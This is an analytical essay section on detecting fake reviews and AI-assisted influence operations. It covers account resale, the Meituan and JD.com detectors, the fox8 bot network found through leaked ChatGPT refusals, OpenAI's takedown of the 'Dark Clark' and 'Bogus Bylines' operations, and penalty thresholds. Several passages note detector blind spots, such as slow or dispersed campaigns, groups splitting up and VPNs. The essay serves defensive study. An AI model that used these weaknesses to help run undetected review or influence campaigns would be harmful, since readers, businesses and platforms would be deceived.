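Account age is weaker evidence than it seems because people sell old accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts for sale and found median prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. It reports that 30% of sold accounts dated from before 2020, and that platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the accounts it identified as fraudulent. The trade appears to be growing. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 listings on one marketplace, Fameswap, where an earlier study had found 3,112 between 2019 and 2021. A listing may not lead to a sale, though, and some had inflated prices. The median prices would deter a campaign that needed 40 old accounts for a single restaurant, but an agent with many clients might pay them. Treating new accounts as suspicious also penalises honest newcomers.

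Shared devices and IP addresses can expose accounts that one person runs, but not accounts that many people created separately. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid online workers about $252 to create 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. Searching for a common creator would not link these accounts, although later logins from the client's devices might.

Requiring proof of purchase raises the cost of fake reviews further. But according to *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), it did not stop recruited buyers on Amazon, whose reviews also lack the usual bursts and repeated wording. The requirement also excludes honest people who paid in cash or received the product as a gift.

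Repeated work for the same sellers is harder to hide, because sellers hire from the same pool of reviewers, as He and colleagues argue. But honest reviewers who live near each other or like the same author also review many of the same things, so even this signal needs a comparison group.

### Purchase and device records on live platforms

The Chinese retail platform Meituan has tested a detector that uses purchase records to find people who abuse discounts (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025, *PromoGuardian*). These included organised groups who bought subsidised goods to resell, and dealers who arranged purchases to collect cashback. Discount abuse poses the same problem as review spam, because 82% of the people in the reported cases were ordinary customers who had also made legitimate purchases in the previous month.

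The detector links two customers if they bought the same product on the same day and also had something else in common, such as the shop, delivery location, group chat, coupon or shared web link. The strength of each kind of link is

w = (times both appear together / m) × 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where m is the number of appearances by the more active of the two. A customer who appears ten times, eight of them with the same companion, has a link of 0.80 to that companion. But two strangers who each appear once, on the same day, have a link of 0.73. The formula barely penalises a single coincidence.

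A graph neural network with attention then combines the links. The detector starts with the accounts that have the most unusual results and adds others strongly linked to them. On two weeks of public data, it reached 91% precision and 70% recall, while Fraudar reached 47% and 48%.

The 91% combines two different results. Among flagged accounts that Meituan had already labelled, 99.5% were fraudsters. For the rest, staff checked a sample of groups, and scaling up their results gave an estimated 20,979 fraudsters and 8,075 wrongly flagged accounts, a precision of 72%. The 72% is a better guide to how reliable a new accusation would be.

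In a week of live use, the detector had a precision of 93% and prevented average losses of $27,945 a day. Li and colleagues counted people as fraudsters if Meituan's own risk rules graded them as risky, so this precision measures agreement with those rules. The researchers could not measure live recall. At 93% precision, the detector would wrongly flag more than 2,500 people a day.

To explain the mistakes on the public data, the researchers examined the ten largest groups of wrongly flagged customers, all of whom had used shops where fraud was taking place. In these groups, 92% of customers had bought the popular products that the fraudsters were targeting, and 79% had made fewer than five purchases. The weak penalty for a single coincidence may have contributed to these errors. When Meituan applied its rules to all the wrongly flagged accounts, it graded only 479 as medium risk, so most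 would have escaped punishment. Of the fraudsters the detector missed, 85% were in groups of fewer than ten. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups could split up to avoid detection, but argue that this would raise their costs.

JD.com, another Chinese retailer, uses device records against fake reviews. In *JARVIS*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that starts with one suspect review and retrieves the 25 reviews most similar to it in wording and photographs. It then adds the users, devices and IP addresses behind them, and other reviews from the same sources at around the same time. A language model examines the connections and produces a risk level with an explanation. JD.com handles high-risk cases automatically and sends medium-risk cases to human inspectors.

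On 300,000 reviews, the system reached 98.8% precision and 90.1% recall, compared with 95.3% and 83.0% for JD.com's existing detector. FraudSquad reached only 68.6% precision and 60.1% recall on the same data, far below its scores on the AI-written Amazon reviews. Removing the users, devices and other shared items lowered the new system's performance more than removing the related reviews. Lu and colleagues don't explain who labelled the 300,000 reviews. If the labels came partly from device records, a detector that uses those records would have an advantage.

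Inspectors needed 75% less time per case in live use, but a persuasive written explanation could make them less likely to look for innocent explanations. The system is also weak against slow campaigns because it keeps only 30 days of reviews for comparison, so it would have about 20 of the busy shop's 40 bought reviews at any time. It runs only when review statistics look abnormal or somebody requests a check, and a dispersed campaign may not trigger it.

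### How investigators exposed real AI-assisted campaigns

Yang and Menczer found a network of AI-run Twitter accounts because its operator carelessly let the accounts post some of ChatGPT's refusals. They searched posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They inspected 100 of these and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone was weak evidence that an account was AI-run.

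Some of the bot-like accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites, and 1,140 of the 9,112 accounts had linked to at least one of them. The researchers named the network fox8 after one of the sites. The three sites shared an IP address and had all been registered within two days in February 2023. Because the researchers chose the accounts by these links, the links are not independent evidence that the accounts belonged together. The accounts' replies to each other are better evidence, since a pair of fox8 accounts was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of other accounts that had posted the phrase.

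Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts individually, caught almost none of them. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, so a rule against new accounts would have missed them too.

The count of 1,140 leaves out any fox8 accounts that never posted a telltale phrase. Such phrases would probably be rarer in a review campaign, because requests for harmful content caused 81% of the posts that revealed the use of AI, and a model is unlikely to refuse a request for a pleasant restaurant review. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "the tip of the iceberg" because other operators may be more careful, and a simple keyword filter would have blocked these posts.

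OpenAI caught two larger operations through their use of ChatGPT. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own research. A detector of AI writing would have found little in that research.

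The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes the researcher Darren Linvill as saying this shortcut "helped get them caught". The reports were valuable evidence but unreliable, because the operators also claimed credit for events they had not caused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says OpenAI compared the reports with outside evidence. For example, the operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email about holding events on Ukraine, and matching stories had appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. An investigator who obtains an agent's list of completed reviews should check it against the site in the same way, because agents also have reasons to exaggerate.

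The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. The comments were the part of the operation most like a review campaign. Both groups used VPNs to hide their locations, so an IP address alone would have been misleading.

OpenAI can observe only the operations that use its own models, so it would have no records of an operator who runs an open-weight model privately. Known cases also over-represent careless operators. Suppose half of operators are careless, and investigators catch 50% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Careless operators would then make up 91% of known cases. A detector trained on those cases would learn mostly from mistakes that careful operators don't make.

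### Matching the response to the harm of a mistake

A site that suspects a campaign can do several things short of banning accounts:

| Response | Effect on a campaign | Harm to an honest reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay publication | Postpones the benefit and gives the site time to gather evidence | The review appears late |
| Lower its rank or weight | Reduces its influence on readers and ratings | The opinion counts for less, often without the reviewer knowing |
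| Label the reviews or the business | Warns readers but leaves the reviews visible | Readers distrust an honest person or business |
| Remove reviews or accounts | Ends their direct influence | The reviewer loses their voice, and a ban may erase years of honest reviews |

The evidence needed for each response depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If acting against a fake account does an amount of good B, and acting against a genuine one does an amount of harm H, the site should act only when the probability that the account is fake is above

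H / (H + B)

Suppose removing an honest account does ten times as much harm as removing a fake one does good. The site then needs at least a 91% probability that an account is fake before removing it, and two independent checks give only 88%. If halving the weight of an honest review does twice as much harm as halving the weight of a fake one does good, the threshold is 67%, so the two checks are enough. If delaying an honest review does a fifth as much harm as delaying a fake one does good, the threshold is 17%, and the first check alone is enough because it gives 29%. These ratios are value judgements, so a site should set them before it knows which businesses they will affect.

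Delaying reviews works best against a campaign meant to get quick results, and does little against one already planned to last two months. Delaying a compliment does little damage, but delaying a warning about food poisoning could leave other customers at risk.

Reducing the weight of suspect reviews limits their effect without deciding whether each one is fake. If the site gives the busy shop's 40 bought reviews half weight, the shop's average rating drops from 4.14 to 4.08. An organiser is also less likely to notice this than removal, which is obvious and may prompt a second round of reviews, like the one promised to a store on Dianping. But an honest reviewer may not notice the change either, and so cannot appeal against it.

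Labeling a business can drive customers away from an owner who did nothing wrong. A rival could even buy conspicuous fake praise for the business to trigger a label. Before labeling a business, a site should have evidence connecting the owner to the campaign, such as payments or messages. Without that evidence, it can still discount the reviews.

Meituan matched its penalties to the risk level in one case involving 319 accounts. It banned 162 for six months and 101 for one month, and warned the other 56. The three dealers who organised the scheme lost their promotions and cashback for six months. The group cost Meituan $1,023, or about $3 per account, so a six-month ban seems severe for someone who was helping a friend. Under the same penalties, the 479 honest customers whom the rules graded as medium risk in the earlier test would each have lost their account for a month. A review site could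 instead remove only the reviews it has good evidence against, tell the reviewer why, and restore them if the reviewer can show a genuine visit that nobody paid for.
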